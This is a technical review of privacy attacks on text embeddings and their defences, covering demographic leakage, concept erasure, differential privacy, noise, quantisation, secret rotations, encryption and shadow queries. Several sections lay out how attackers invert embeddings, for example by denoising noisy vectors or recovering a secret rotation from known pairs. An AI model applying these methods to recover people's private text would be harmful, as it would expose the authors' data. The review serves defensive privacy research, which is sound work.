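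The choice of data matters just as much. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on age and gender. Without a defence, an attacker trained on one collection of tweets predicted age with 67.9% accuracy for other writers in that collection, but with only 50.3% to 51.0% accuracy on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. The gender attacker's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 50.9% on tweets by 100 new authors. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned accidental patterns in one sample, and called for tests on new samples and other kinds of text.

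This result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a model is biased in general, but it is less reassuring about privacy. Barrett and colleagues tested the trained attackers on new text but did not train new ones on it, so an attacker trained on labelled blog posts might still recover age from blog-post vectors. The result suggests that an attacker needs labelled examples that closely resemble the target texts. Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, and they say their findings leave Elazar and Goldberg's main point about adversarial training intact.

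An attacker's average accuracy can hide a much higher risk to some people. Elazar and Goldberg repeated their race and sentiment experiment ten times, with a new encoder and attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them (82%). Individual attackers were right less than 60% of the time overall. A real attacker would usually have vectors from only one encoder and couldn't combine guesses this way. Still, the people who wrote those tweets were at much greater risk than the average suggests, so a report on a release should include the accuracy of the attacker's most confident guesses.

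Finally, the test covers only secrets that someone has labels for. Most of the studies here test gender, age or race because datasets with those labels exist. A vector that passes the test for gender may still reveal religion or an illness, or enough of the wording to reconstruct the text.

### How researchers apply the test now

Recent studies make this test more rigorous. Liu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues tested their attackers only on people absent from the training data. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, attack with several nonlinear classifiers and report the highest accuracy any of them reaches. They also plot the attacker's accuracy against the main task's throughout the erasure, averaged over five runs, to show how much accuracy the main task loses for each reduction in leakage.

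Earlier methods did poorly by this standard, although several had been designed to stop nonlinear attackers. With the best of them applied to BERT vectors adjusted for the main task, the attacker still scored 12 to 14 points higher than it would have by always guessing the most common answer. On unadjusted vectors, the gap was 8 to 12 points.

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, tries to make the vectors statistically independent of the secret. It estimates their dependence as

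HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where n is the number of texts, K holds the similarities between every pair of vectors, L holds the similarities between every pair of secrets, and H subtracts the averages. The value is high when people with similar vectors tend to share a secret. With suitable measures of similarity, its true value is zero only if the two are independent, in which case no attacker could learn anything. Obliviator lowers the estimate in stages while trying to keep the information the main task needs.

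The attackers performed close to the baseline in all the main comparisons. With vectors from the language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B and labels for the main task, Obliviator hid gender in biographies and only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting professions. Accuracy fell more with BERT, and also when Obliviator had no labels for the main task.

I find these results more convincing than the earlier ones, but they don't prove independence. Akbari and colleagues can only estimate the dependence from a finite sample, and they found that a skewed sample makes the trade-off worse. They also continue the erasure until their attackers come close to the baseline, so they use the same classifiers to decide when to stop and to measure success. This is a much milder problem than relying on an adversary that takes part in training. Testing with different attackers, chosen by someone else and trained only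 on the final vectors, would resolve it.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. It proposes a network that splits a vector into the secret and a remainder independent of the secret, and can rebuild the original vector from the two. Its guarantee against nonlinear attackers follows from that independence, so the protection in practice depends on how closely training achieves it.

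### The case for a formal guarantee

A guarantee that covers every possible attacker would avoid most of these difficulties. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020) argues for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a vector reveals, and obtains it by adding random noise. Its main advantage for released vectors is that nothing an attacker computes from the noisy vector can weaken the limit, so the owner doesn't have to predict future attacks.

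Lyu and colleagues still tested their protection against a trained attacker. On blogs, the attacker's average accuracy for age and gender was 66.1% without protection, 65.0% after adversarial training and 50.3% with noise. Always guessing the most common answers would have scored 53.0%. An attacker that scores below this hasn't been trained well enough to show how much protection the noise gives.

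The proof also needs checking. Lyu and colleagues set the noise according to how much each of the vector's 768 numbers could change separately, but changing one word in a text can alter all of them at once, so the guarantee for the whole vector is much weaker than they state.

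## Does adding noise protect an embedding?

A small amount of random noise almost completely stops the 2023 version of Vec2Text and barely affects search. However, an attack built for noisy embeddings recovers much of the text.

Morris and colleagues tested the defence by adding a separate random number to every entry of an embedding:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

The entries of ε come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the noise level. The attack on GTR-base embeddings used ten rounds of correction. Search quality is the NDCG@10 score, averaged over the BEIR search benchmarks with texts cut to 32 tokens. NDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

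| Noise level | Search quality | BLEU of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search quality fell by 2% and BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. Noise at 0.001 barely weakened the attack, while noise at 0.1 made search useless. Morris and colleagues add that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out inferring more general information, such as the area of medicine a note comes from.

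Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five of the datasets and found the same pattern, with 0.01 again the best noise level. They warn that the level needs careful tuning because a poor choice can easily harm search.

Search still works with noise at 0.01 because random noise is spread over all 768 directions of the embedding. In total, the noise moves the embedding by about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, which is a lot for a vector of length 1. But a search score depends only on how far the document's embedding points along the query's, and the noise typically changes that by only 0.01. At a noise level of 0.1, the score changes by about 0.1, enough to push many irrelevant documents above the right one.

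### Rounding the numbers instead

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to a quarter and needs no noise level. In the simpler of the two methods that Seputis and colleagues tested, the largest entry m becomes 127, every other entry is scaled to match, and the results are rounded to whole numbers. Undoing the scaling gives

x̂ᵢ = (m / 127) × round(127 xᵢ / m)

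For example, if m is 0.127, an entry of 0.0456 becomes 46 and then 0.046. The other method spreads 256 levels between the smallest and largest entries, and its results were almost identical.

| Dataset | Search quality, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281, 0.281 | 59.1, 19.0 |
| FiQA (financial posts) | 0.207, 0.206 | 38.5, 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 0.246, 0.245 | 63.1, 20.7 |
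| Quora (questions) | 0.844, 0.844 | 35.9, 27.3 |
| SciFact (scientific texts) | 0.261, 0.256 | 56.6, 24.2 |

The size of the drop is puzzling. If the largest entry of an embedding is 0.2, the typical rounding error is about 0.0005. Noise twice that large lowered the BLEU score of Morris and colleagues' attack by only a tenth. Unless a few entries are very large, rounding error alone doesn't seem big enough to explain the result. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

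Unlike adding noise, rounding gives the same result every time, so an attacker who knows the method can round the embeddings of their own guesses, and the right guess will match the target exactly. Seputis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train on quantised embeddings or try to restore the lost detail.

### Why noise stops Vec2Text

Vec2Text improves a guess by comparing its embedding with the target. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues consider an attacker who can query only the noisy version of the encoder. The target and the guess then carry separate noise, and the attacker sees

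(z − φ(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

where z is the target's clean embedding, φ(x̂) is the guess's, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the two doses of noise. Subtracting one random dose from another doesn't cancel them. It doubles the variance, so the typical length of the noise rises by a factor of √2. For 768 numbers at a level of 0.01, that is 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one dose.

As the guess improves, only the first bracket shrinks. In the example of the artist Nabo Gass, a guess with the wrong birthday and town had a similarity of 0.99 to the target. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of only 0.14. The corrector has to detect this difference despite a noise vector almost three times as long.

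The difference is still present in the noisy embedding, even though the corrector can't detect it. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the search to two texts with a similarity of 0.99, one of them the original, and picks the one whose embedding is closer to the noisy target. If the attacker has clean embeddings of both candidates, only the noise along the line between them affects the choice. That noise is about 0.01, while the two embeddings are 0.14 apart, so the attacker is almost never wrong. If the candidates' embeddings are noisy too, the attacker picks the wrong text about 3% of the time.

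An attacker can often avoid having noise added to their own guesses. Anyone can download GTR-base and embed guesses without noise. If the encoder is private, the attacker can submit the same guess many times and average the results, which removes most of the noise. Even with noise-free guesses, noise at 0.1 on the target embedding would limit the attacker to being right about three times in four, but search failed at that noise level.

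An attacker can't use averaging to reduce the noise in the target embedding if the owner releases only one noisy copy. If the owner adds fresh noise for each request, averaging four copies halves the noise. The owner should therefore add noise once and store the result.

### An attack trained on noisy embeddings

The obvious response is to remove the noise before inverting the embedding. A denoiser is a network h that takes a noisy embedding y and estimates the clean one. Training normally minimises ‖h(y) − z‖², which requires the clean embedding z. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees one, and use Stein's unbiased risk estimate instead:

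L = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the noise level, d is the number of entries, and div h(y) measures how strongly each output entry responds to a small change in the matching input entry. The first term penalises the denoiser for moving the embedding far from the value the attacker observed, so on its own it would be smallest if the denoiser left the embedding unchanged. The second term penalises the denoiser for passing small fluctuations through, since many of them are noise.

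If a denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is d, so L = 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the average squared error of the untreated noisy embedding. For Gaussian noise, L equals the true squared error on average for any reasonably smooth denoiser, so an attacker can minimise the error without seeing a clean embedding.

The full attack has four stages:

1. Train the denoiser on noisy embeddings alone.
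2. Train a language model to write out texts from their denoised embeddings.
3. Train both together, so that the denoiser keeps the details the language model needs.
4. Train a Vec2Text corrector that compares the denoised target with the denoised embedding of each guess.

Wang and colleagues trained the attack on up to seven million texts and tested it on texts of at most 32 tokens, with noise at 0.01. The table converts their BLEU scores to the usual scale of 0 to 100.

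| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings | 62.5 | 0.87 | 43.9 | 0.76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean, tested on noisy | 13.5 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 0.32 |
| Vec2Text trained and tested on noisy | 19.2 | 0.58 | 12.5 | 0.40 |
| Denoiser without joint training | 36.2 | 0.72 | 26.9 | 0.59 |
| Full denoising attack | 48.8 | 0.77 | 31.5 | 0.63 |
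| ZSInvert | 1.3 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.12 |

The headline result is a 154% relative gain in BLEU on GTR-base, from 19.2 for a Vec2Text model retrained on noisy embeddings to 48.8. An owner who tested the defence by retraining Vec2Text would have concluded that noise worked well. A fair test needs an attacker that is both retrained on noisy embeddings and designed to deal with the defence.

These reconstructions are still partial. A token F1 of 0.77 means the attack recovers roughly three words in four, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many texts or names it recovers exactly. The denoiser also removes less noise than the scores might suggest. After the first stage, it had reduced the squared error by 29% for GTR-base and 24% for GTE-base. Joint training made it slightly worse at removing noise but better at preserving the information the language model used.

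Wang and colleagues tested ZSInvert because its developers had presented it as robust to noise. Its reconstructions had embeddings quite similar to those of the original texts (0.86 for GTR-base and 0.96 for GTE-base) but shared few words with the originals. Word overlap is a harsh measure for ZSInvert, which is better suited to finding out what a text is about, but the denoising attack was far better at recovering wording.

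It also worked on some kinds of text it hadn't trained on. On medical exam questions, it scored 48.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the retrained Vec2Text and 66.9 for the attack on clean embeddings. On news, it scored only 7.9, up from 5.3, but even the attack on clean embeddings reached just 10.2. Varying the noise level a little wouldn't help the owner much. An attack trained at a noise level of 0.01 still scored 39.7 on GTR-base embeddings with twice as much noise.

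The attack assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the attacker knows its level or can estimate it. Anyone who can query the noisy encoder can easily estimate the level, because results for the same text differ only by the noise. Ten queries give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.85% of the level. A different kind of noise would invalidate the formula, but many attackers don't need the formula, because anyone who can download the encoder can add noise to clean embeddings and train an ordinary denoiser on the pairs. Wang and colleagues' attacker works under tighter restrictions, so their scores probably understate the danger for public encoders.

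The effect of a given noise level also depends on the length of the embedding vector. The same noise level of 0.01 reduced the similarity between noisy and clean embeddings to 0.966 for GTE-base and 0.918 for GTR-base, probably because the GTR-base vectors were shorter, at about 0.64 instead of 1. An owner who copies a noise level from a paper may therefore add more or less noise, relative to the length of their embeddings, than the researchers did.

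### What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a noisy output, whatever attack they use. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, use the local version, in which the user adds the noise before sharing anything. A random method M satisfies it if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every output o,

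Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = o]

In this formula, ε is a number called the privacy budget, not the random noise. Suppose an attacker is deciding whether a message was "I have diabetes" or "I have a cold". Seeing the output can multiply the odds for either one by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from one in a million |
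|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 2.2% |

An ε of 5 may be adequate against someone with no idea what the text says, but it offers almost no protection against someone who has narrowed the text down to two possibilities. Both judgments assume the attacker learns as much as ε allows, and a real attacker may learn much less.

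The guarantee also depends on its unit, meaning how much x and x′ may differ. Maheshwari and colleagues protect the whole text, so x and x′ can be any two texts. Lyu and colleagues protect one word at a time, so x and x′ differ by a single word. Under this second definition, a budget of 1 per word becomes 5 for a five-word secret, because all five words may change.

### A guarantee that was 768 times too strong

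Lyu and colleagues rescaled each entry of a BERT embedding to lie between 0 and 1, then added noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The scale of the noise must be Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest possible total change across all the entries. They set Δ to 1, but that is the most a single entry can change.

Maheshwari and colleagues gave a counterexample. The vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in every position, so Δ can be as large as the number of entries, and the published budgets must be multiplied by that number. For BERT-base, it is 768. The strictest budget, 0.05, becomes 38.4, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁶. A budget of 1 becomes 768. Maheshwari and colleagues call the corrected guarantees "essentially void".

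Lyu and colleagues also deleted words at random before computing the embedding. By their formula, deleting half the words lowers a budget of 1 to 0.62, but it lowers the corrected budget of 768 by only 0.7.

At the strictest setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 28, while the numbers it is added to lie between 0 and 1. With that much noise, no method could tell apart even the two most different vectors possible more than about three times in four. The reported accuracy in choosing among ten blog topics was 96.7%, almost the same as without noise. A single vector of 768 numbers with this much noise could not give that accuracy, so the experiment probably differed from its description.

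Maheshwari and colleagues fix the proof by dividing each embedding by the sum of its entries' absolute values. The absolute differences between two such embeddings add up to at most 2, so noise with a scale of 2/ε is enough for any pair of texts. With 768 entries, the average entry has a size of 0.0013, while the noise at ε = 10 has a scale of 0.2, about 150 times as large. A classifier trained on such vectors can still learn a broad category by combining many entries, but finding one particular document is much harder. Maheshwari and colleagues combined the noise with adversarial training and report that this leaked less than adversarial training alone, with comparable accuracy on the main task.

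Other published privacy guarantees for text have failed. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) proved that ADePT, a program that rewrites texts to protect their authors, isn't differentially private. Its noise was too small by a factor of at least six, even in a favourable case. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) proved that DPText, a method for private text representations, isn't differentially private either, because it drew its random noise incorrectly. These failures are a reason to have someone else check the proof and the code before relying on a formal guarantee.

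### Protection that depends on distance

Ordinary local differential privacy requires a message about diabetes to be hard to distinguish from an unpaid invoice, which destroys most of what makes an embedding useful. Metric differential privacy relaxes this by letting the limit grow with the distance d(x, x′) between two inputs:

Pr[M(x) = o] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) = o]

Feyisetan and colleagues applied this version to word embeddings, according to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026). The unit is a single word for word embeddings and the whole text for a sentence embedding. In the word version, the noise makes similar words harder to tell apart than unrelated ones.

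Suppose ε is 10 and the embeddings have length 1. Two texts with a similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so the odds between them can change by a factor of at most about 4. Two texts with a similarity of 0 are 1.41 apart, and the limit is about 1.4 million. An attacker could learn the topic but not much about the exact wording, which sounds like a good compromise for search.

The standard method adds noise in a random direction with an average length of n/ε, where n is the number of entries in the embedding. With 768 entries and ε = 10, the average length is about 77, but Morris and colleagues' search had already failed with noise about 2.8 long. Reducing the length to 0.28, which was harmless to search, takes an ε of about 2,800. The odds between the two similar texts could then change by a factor of about e³⁹⁰, which is no protection. The earlier example with two candidates suggests that this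 bound isn't just overly cautious, because an attacker with clean embeddings could tell those two texts apart.

### Aiming the noise at chosen words

Tsai and colleagues try to get more protection from the same amount of noise. Their method, SPARSE, asks the owner which words to protect, such as names or diseases, and then adds most of the noise to the entries that reveal them. To find those entries, it takes sentences that contain the words and makes copies without them. A classifier learns to tell the two sets of embeddings apart using as few entries as possible. Each entry i then gets a weight sᵢ according to how much it helped, and the noise z has a probability proportional to

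exp(−ε √(Σ zᵢ² / sᵢ))

A large weight allows more noise in that entry. The weights average 1, which keeps the noise comparable with the standard method, where every weight is 1.

The researchers attacked the embeddings with Vec2Text, which they retrained on the output of each defence. Leakage is the percentage of sensitive words that appear in the reconstructions. Usefulness on STS12 is the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity, and usefulness on FiQA is NDCG@10. Both usefulness scores are multiplied by 100.

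| Noise | STS12, leakage | STS12, usefulness | FiQA, leakage | FiQA, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 33.6 |
| Uniform, ε = 10 | 22.3 | 60.7 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| SPARSE, ε = 10 | 19.3 | 65.3 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Uniform, ε = 20 | 38.2 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 32.2 |
| SPARSE, ε = 20 | 37.0 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 32.7 |

SPARSE does only slightly better than uniform noise in both respects. At ε = 20, where the FiQA embeddings are still almost as useful as they were without noise, the attack recovers more than half of the sensitive words. On STS14, another set of sentence pairs, SPARSE even leaked more than uniform noise at ε = 20, 30 and 40.

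The values of ε are also hard to interpret. Noise with an average length of 77 would make embeddings of length 1 useless, yet at ε = 10 uniform noise reduced usefulness on STS12 by less than a fifth. Either the embeddings were much longer than 1 or the noise was much shorter than the published method specifies. The comparison between defences may still be fair, but ε = 10 in this table doesn't necessarily mean the same thing as in the formula.

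SPARSE has its own formal guarantee, which uses weighted distances between texts. An entry that the classifier ignores can have a weight of about one in a million, so it gets almost no noise. A difference between two texts in that entry then counts up to 1,000 times as much as it would under uniform noise. Anything the owner forgot to list may therefore be poorly protected. When SPARSE was used to protect the names of weekdays, leakage fell by 76% for those words, 46% for similar words and only 12% for unrelated ones.

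On clinical notes at ε = 10, leakage of diseases fell from 70% to 23% with uniform noise and 18% with SPARSE. Leakage of the patient's sex fell from 88% to 43% and 28%, respectively. The figures for sex are less reassuring than they look because an attacker could guess correctly about half the time without any embedding. They measure how often the right word appears in a reconstruction, not how well a classifier could infer the patient's sex.

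The multi-label classifier from 2020, a simpler attack that predicts each word separately, also recovered more than Vec2Text when noise was added. With SPARSE at ε = 10, it found 30% of the sensitive words in STS12, while Vec2Text found 19%. Without noise, Vec2Text was the better attack. None of the attacks included a denoiser, so the true leakage may be higher.

Replacing the sensitive words before computing the embedding is a strong alternative to adding noise. When Tsai and colleagues replaced each one with another of the same kind, such as one city with another, usefulness on STS12 was 64.5, close to the 65.3 for SPARSE at ε = 10, and the text no longer contained the original words. Replacement did worse on FiQA, scoring 18.4 against 23.5 for SPARSE. It also depends on software finding every sensitive word in each new text.

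Both approaches can hide a word without hiding the information it conveys. In one clinical example, the owner wants to protect the word "coronary" in a note about a man with coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. With SPARSE, the attack produces a sentence about a man with "myocardial infarction, congestive heart disease". Tsai and colleagues count this as a successful defence because "coronary" is missing, but anyone reading the reconstruction would know the patient has a heart condition.

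## What protection is there besides noise?

Instead of adding noise, a database owner can change the vectors with a trained network or a secret key, encrypt them, or store the vectors of other texts in their place. The owner can also control what goes into the encoder and who can access its output. Some of these measures hide the text from the company that runs the database, while others protect it only from outsiders.

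### A network trained to hide the wording

Eguard passes each embedding e through a second network and stores only the result, ê. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eguard*, train this network, a 24-layer transformer, to minimise

L = L_task + α I(z, ê) + β I(k, a)

The first term is the loss on a task the vectors must still support, such as classifying sentiment. The second penalises mutual information between the text and the protected vector. Because a text consists of discrete words, the researchers represent it by z, a vector from a network trained to compress and rebuild texts. The third term keeps keywords k distinguishable from their antonyms a, such as "hot" and "cold". The weights α and β set the balance among the three terms.

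Another network, S, estimates I(z, ê) as

mean of S(z, ê) over matching pairs − log(mean of exp S(z, ê) over random pairs)

S learns to give high scores to texts paired with their own vectors. If it can't distinguish matching pairs from random ones, the estimated leak is zero. A weak S therefore makes the leak look smaller than it is, as a weak adversary does in adversarial training.

The table shows results for T5 embeddings, in percent. The attacker is a GPT-2 model that reconstructs the text, scored by token F1. The task score is ROUGE for summaries and accuracy for the other tasks.

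| Task | Attacker, no defence | Attacker, Eguard | Task, no defence | Task, Eguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.9 | 4.8 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Logical inference | 96.5 | 5.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Question retrieval | 98.2 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Summaries | 95.2 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 38.3 |

DPForward, a noise-based defence, lowered the attacker's F1 on the sentiment texts to 9.4% but reduced task accuracy to 60.7%. Training with Eguard took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long per batch as training without it. Protection and accuracy both fell when the researchers applied a network trained on one encoder's vectors to those of another, so an owner would need to train a separate network for each encoder.

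An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (2024), does report tests against adaptive attackers. One attacker trained on a large set of protected vectors and reached an F1 of about 6%. Another trained a network to undo the projection and recovered less than 8% of the tokens. Both tests used only the sentiment texts.

These scores are suspiciously low, because an attacker who ignored the vector and always answered "What is the best way to" would almost certainly score above 3.6% on a collection of questions. The attack models apparently had not even learned which words are common, so their scores are a poor guide to what a better attacker could do.

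The retrieval result also suggests an attack the researchers didn't try. If protected vectors still match similar questions 96.7% of the time, an attacker with a copy of the network can run candidate texts through it and see which one produces the vector closest to the target. Vec2Text relies on the same kind of comparison. The projection may leave all the information in place and only make it harder to extract.

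*Transform Before You Query* (2025) uses a learned transformation to protect the user's query. The transformation lowered Vec2Text's BLEU score on queries from 52.5 to between 0.8 and 2.6, and reduced search recall by about 1%. The method doesn't protect the stored documents, as Kurilenko points out in *SHARD* (2026).

### Secret rotation and scaling

Rotating all the vectors by the same secret angle, or multiplying them all by the same secret number, leaves their cosine similarities unchanged. The three example vectors from the start of this report show why:

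| Text | Original | Rotated by 90° | Multiplied by −2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My knee hurts | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (−7.8, −10.4) |
| I have a sore leg | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (−10.4, −7.8) |
| The invoice is overdue | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (−10.4, 7.8) |

In every column, the two leg complaints have a similarity of 0.96, and the knee and invoice sentences have a similarity of 0. Search works as before as long as the user transforms each query the same way. But an inversion model trained on ordinary embeddings would decode the rotated vectors incorrectly. For example, it would decode the invoice sentence's vector, now (3, 4), as the sentence about the sore knee.

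The factor −2.6 comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (2024), in which Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues propose giving each customer of an embedding service a secret transformation. In their test, the transformation left search results unchanged and reduced Vec2Text's BLEU score from 85.3 to 1.1, but the attacker didn't know about the defence. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that rescaling every vector to length 1 cancels the secret factor except for its sign, and an attacker can try both signs.

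An attacker can't guess a rotation in 768 dimensions but may be able to steal it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) considers an intruder who finds the rotation in the server's configuration files. The researchers ran Vec2Text on 500 rotated vectors that a database had marked as deleted but still kept. ROUGE-L was 0.073 before they reversed the rotation and 0.215 afterwards, about the same as the 0.207 for vectors that had never been rotated.

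An attacker can also work out the secret rotation from known pairs, which are texts matched with their stored vectors. Suppose the attacker knows that the database contains "My knee hurts", whose ordinary embedding is (3, 4), and sees it stored as (−4, 3). The secret rotation must be a quarter turn, so the attacker can turn every other vector back to recover its ordinary embedding. An attacker could get such a pair by adding their own message to the database. Vectors with more dimensions require more pairs, but not many. Kurilenko rotated vectors of 192 numbers and tested how often an attacker could pick out the right paragraph from 100,500 candidates. The attacker succeeded 53.5% of the time with 50 known pairs and 99.8% of the time with 100. About 192 pairs revealed the rotation exactly.

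An attacker with a large collection of rotated vectors can recover the rotation even without known pairs, because rotation preserves the distances between vectors. Dar's mini-vec2vec matches two collections by such distance patterns and assumes that they differ by roughly a rotation. That assumption is exactly true when the only protection is a secret rotation of a known encoder's vectors.

Two recent schemes try to reveal less of this geometry. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) approximately preserves the distances from a query to the documents but obscures the distances between documents. An attacker who knew the text of enough queries might still work out a document's position from its distances to those queries.

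Kurilenko's own scheme, SHARD, leaves a short part of each vector unrotated for a rough first search. It then divides the documents into groups and rotates the rest of each vector with a different key for each group. Using 256 groups instead of one raised the number of known pairs an attacker needed from 32 to 8,192 when those pairs were scattered over the whole collection. When the attacker had no pairs, Vec2Text's token F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.24. But when the unrotated part was long, eight pairs were enough to regain much of that lost accuracy. Kurilenko presents the scheme as a trade-off, not a guarantee.

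Zhuang and colleagues also recommend product quantisation, which divides a vector into blocks and replaces each block with the number of the closest entry in a codebook. The attack's BLEU score fell from 79.2 to 2.2, with no loss in search quality. One of their settings gave each of the 768 numbers its own block with 256 possible values, which should lose very little information, so the attack probably received the codes without the codebook. With the codebook, Kurilenko rebuilt vectors from only 48 bytes each, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.95. Searching normally requires the codebook, so a thief who copies the whole database will often get it too.

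### Searching encrypted vectors

Ordinary encryption makes a stored vector useless without the key. In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a language model given encrypted vectors produced fluent sentences unrelated to the originals, just as it did when given random numbers. But a server can't compare ordinarily encrypted vectors, so someone has to decrypt them before each search.

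Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the query's embedding is (3, 4) and the document's is (4, 3). The user sends an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4. The server multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 3, then adds the results to get an encrypted 24, the numerator of the cosine similarity. The server can't read the query or the score because only someone with the key can decrypt them.

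Kurilenko measured this step with CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic. The user's device first chose 128 candidate documents, and the server scored them against the encrypted query. This took a median of 2.4 seconds for vectors of 384 numbers, and the user uploaded 10 megabytes and downloaded 30. Packing several query vectors together cut the upload to 1.3 megabytes but raised the time to 3.0 seconds. Without encryption, a processor can do the roughly 49,000 multiplications needed to score 128 such vectors in well under a millisecond, so encryption makes this step more than a thousand times slower.

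Ranking is harder than scoring because CKKS can add and multiply but can't directly check which of two numbers is larger. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *GoldenRetriever* that picking the top results under encryption took more than 10,000 seconds per query, even for modest-sized collections. Their alternative selects every document whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, which requires one test per document instead of comparisons between pairs. The server doesn't learn which documents matched, because it returns the whole collection in encrypted form with the unselected documents replaced by zeros, but this means the response grows with the collection.

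Encryption protects the query, but the documents and their embeddings remain readable on the server. A second server holds the decryption key, runs the language model and reads the selected documents. If one company runs both servers, it can also decrypt the queries.

*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts both the queries and the documents, which protects the stored vectors from the database operator. On 100,000 items, a search took just under 1.3 seconds with 72% recall when the server worked alone, and about 7.9 seconds with 74% recall when the user's device helped with the ranking. In both cases, the search missed about a quarter of the items it should have found. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that computation and data traffic can become a bottleneck when a database is large or many people search it at once.

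### Shadow queries

Feng and colleagues store the embeddings of questions about a document in place of the document's own. Their scheme, SHAQ, works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten short queries that someone might use to find the document.
2. The owner embeds these "shadow queries" and stores the vectors in random order, mixed with those of other documents.
3. A separate table records which document each vector belongs to.
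4. A search finds the shadow queries closest to the user's query and looks up their documents in the table.

The attacker in their threat model is a database operator or intruder who can read the stored vectors and query the encoder but doesn't tamper with the system. This attacker must not be able to read the table, because it shows which vectors belong together.

The scheme requires ten vectors per document instead of one. With 768 four-byte numbers per vector, that is about 31 kilobytes instead of 3. The owner also has to run a language model over the whole collection once, and Feng and colleagues used one with 32 billion parameters. Search quality changed little, with changes in NDCG@10 ranging from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038 across ten datasets.

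Feng and colleagues cut the documents to 32 tokens and attacked the vectors with Vec2Text. ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words between the reconstruction and the document, averaged 0.27, compared with 0.69 to 0.98 across the datasets without the defense. An adaptive attacker who knew the scheme took one vector, found the nine most similar to it, reconstructed all ten queries and asked a language model to piece the document together. This raised the average to 0.34, with a maximum of 0.45 on one dataset.

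SHAQ is better suited to hiding a document's exact wording than the facts in it. Vec2Text's reconstructions have low ROUGE-1 scores against the documents, but so do the true shadow queries, whose average of 0.28 is almost the same. The attack may well have recovered most of the queries, which are short and therefore easy targets. One query in the paper is about whether raising the level of a certain protein reduces tumours in multiple myeloma, which reveals much of the document's subject. A shadow query for a patient's record could reveal the diagnosis just as plainly.

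### Controls before and around the vector

The simplest protection is to remove sensitive words before computing the embedding, or to replace them as Tsai and colleagues did. "Anna told her doctor about the pain on Monday" becomes "[Name] told her doctor about the pain on [day]". However good inversion becomes, an attacker can only guess "Anna" from the remaining words, a certainty that noise and secret keys don't offer.

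As with replacement, the software can miss names, and the remaining details may still identify the person, for example if a note describes a rare disease in a small town. Redaction also doesn't hide the writer's style. A search for "Anna" no longer works after redaction, but the owner can keep names in a separate, better-protected field and filter by them.

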